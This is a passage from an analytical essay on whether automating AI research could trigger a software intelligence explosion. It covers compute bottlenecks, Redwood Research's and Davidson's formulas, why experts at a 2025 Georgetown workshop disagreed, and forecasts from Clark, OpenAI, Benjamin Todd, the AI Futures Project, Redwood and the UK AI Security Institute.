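Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller, because companies probably measure their methods every few months. Training compute that triples each year grows by a factor of only 1.4 in four months, so new methods have had little time to benefit from larger runs. But he is guessing at how often companies measure, and he wants them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. He concludes that scale-dependent methods do not greatly hinder an explosion, but he does not settle whether r is above 1 to begin with.

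### Could AI make up for slower compute growth?

Researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. If Claude Opus 5.5 were as efficient in a company's own research as it was in TasteVal, the effect would be like having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. By Redwood Research's formula, algorithmic progress would then be about 1.45 times as fast. The efficiency may not carry over, because the TasteVal tasks were small and gave the model a score.

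Agents can also reduce the compute each experiment needs by speeding up the code or stopping hopeless runs early. To predict whether a method will work at scale, they can test it at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, which takes much less compute than a full training run. Khatri and colleagues forecast reinforcement learning results this way, though they extrapolated only over short distances.

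General gains in efficiency help too. If a new method trains the same model with a sixth of the compute, every test on a model of that quality also takes about a sixth as much. The saving doesn't last if companies then need to test on better models, as they probably will.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to speed up researchers to offset a slowdown in compute growth. Kwa assumes compute triples every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6. If compute grew by Nesov's 1.4 times a year instead, that factor would fall to about 1.2. AI would then have to make researchers 1.9 times as fast each year as they were the year before. After two years they would have to work 3.5 times as fast as at the start of the slowdown, and after five years 23 times as fast.

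Recent gains have been quicker than that. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the spring of 2026. By Kwa's method, this means productivity rose from 1.6 to 2.8 times the old level in about half a year. These gains don't show that such growth can last five years, and Redwood Research warns that its formula may fail once staff work more than about 30 times as fast. Partial automation could therefore plausibly hold off the effect of slower compute growth on research for two or three years. After that, automation would probably have to be nearly full to keep doing so. This calculation leaves out the progress that comes directly from larger training runs, which faster researchers can't replace unless they also find better methods than before.

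Training time is another limit, one of the possible bottlenecks that Eth and Davidson (2025) consider in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If a full training run takes three and a half months, a company that trains its models one after another can complete only three or four generations a year, even if it finds the improvements for each in a day. It can shorten the runs, but then each model gets less training on the same chips.

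### Why experts disagree

In July 2025, experts at the Georgetown workshop repeatedly misunderstood one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas.

| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research |
| --- | --- |
| Explosion | Productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold and more, and faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks |
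| Fizzle | Automation continues, but the improvements it finds are too small to sustain acceleration |
| Amdahl's law | AI never manages some of the work, and people doing that work set the pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

In Davidson's model, AI progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Patel's argument about learning from experience fits Amdahl's law, under which the tasks that aren't automated limit the overall speedup. Narayanan's argument about the work between well-defined tasks is closer to the "expanding pie" view, in which automating some tasks creates new ones for people.

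Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a slower rise to an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle this in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. In 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could call this a sign of limited intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, an optimist expects the rest to follow sooner, but a sceptic replies that AI has taken over the tasks that were easiest to describe and check.

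METR's finding is open to both readings. It concerns progress on well-defined tasks, so it can't show that AI is taking over the rest of research. But it does count somewhat against the Amdahl picture. If progress doubled entirely because of AI, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 times as fast on Redwood Research's figures, so the work that AI leaves untouched could make up at most 40% of the total, though 40% would still be far too much for a tenfold speedup.

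### What the forecasts assume

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark doesn't expect AI to build its own successor without human involvement in 2026, but he puts the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He thinks a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two, and that leading models will take longer because they are expensive and depend on many skilled people. His estimate assumes that skill at checkable tasks is enough for research, since he thinks engineering drives most progress. He also thinks models may become more creative if scaling trends continue, though that part of his forecast depends on text and computing power not running out.

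In aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, OpenAI rejects the same premise. It can still accept the forecasts about text and computing power, since those limits would mostly take effect after that date. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. Anthropic likewise says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. To meet its target, OpenAI has to close the gap in choosing goals in about 15 months.

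Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives a faster forecast. He extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be automated at the same rate as the work already automated. The sixth premise is that it won't be, so the extrapolation can't settle whether that premise is true.

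The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects full automation to set off rapid acceleration, but it thinks computing power would be an important influence on the speed. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to this work, so the cap would cut it by more than three-quarters. A cut of that size in experiment compute would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress, according to Redwood Research's formula. Larsen and Dean thus reject the premise about checkable skills. They also reject the strongest version of the compute premise, since they estimate that even a severe shortage of research compute would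 only delay the explosion.

Redwood Research published a more cautious forecast in an April 2026 post. Its median forecast was four years until AI automates coding and five, or about 2031, until AI matches people at AI research as a whole. Redwood also rejects the sixth premise, but a spending slowdown would start to show around 2031. Because a third of progress comes from larger training runs, this forecast is more vulnerable to the compute premise than Clark's or OpenAI's.

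The post said its forecast for when AI would match people at AI research would shorten sharply, to about two and a half years, if Anthropic's staff really were working four times as fast. At the time, it estimated that they were working about 1.55 times as fast. Cotra later inferred a figure of ten, far above that threshold. By the post's formula, even the speedup of about 1.7 times that forecasters attribute to AI alone implies that staff are working 3.7 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, forecasters who reasoned carefully about bottlenecks have so far underestimated the acceleration.

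The UK AI Security Institute takes neither side. In November 2026, it wrote that there are reasons progress "could slow down as well as speed up". This doesn't contradict any of the sceptical premises, and it fits the calculations here, in which modest changes to the labor exponent or to r can turn a rapid acceleration into a mild one.
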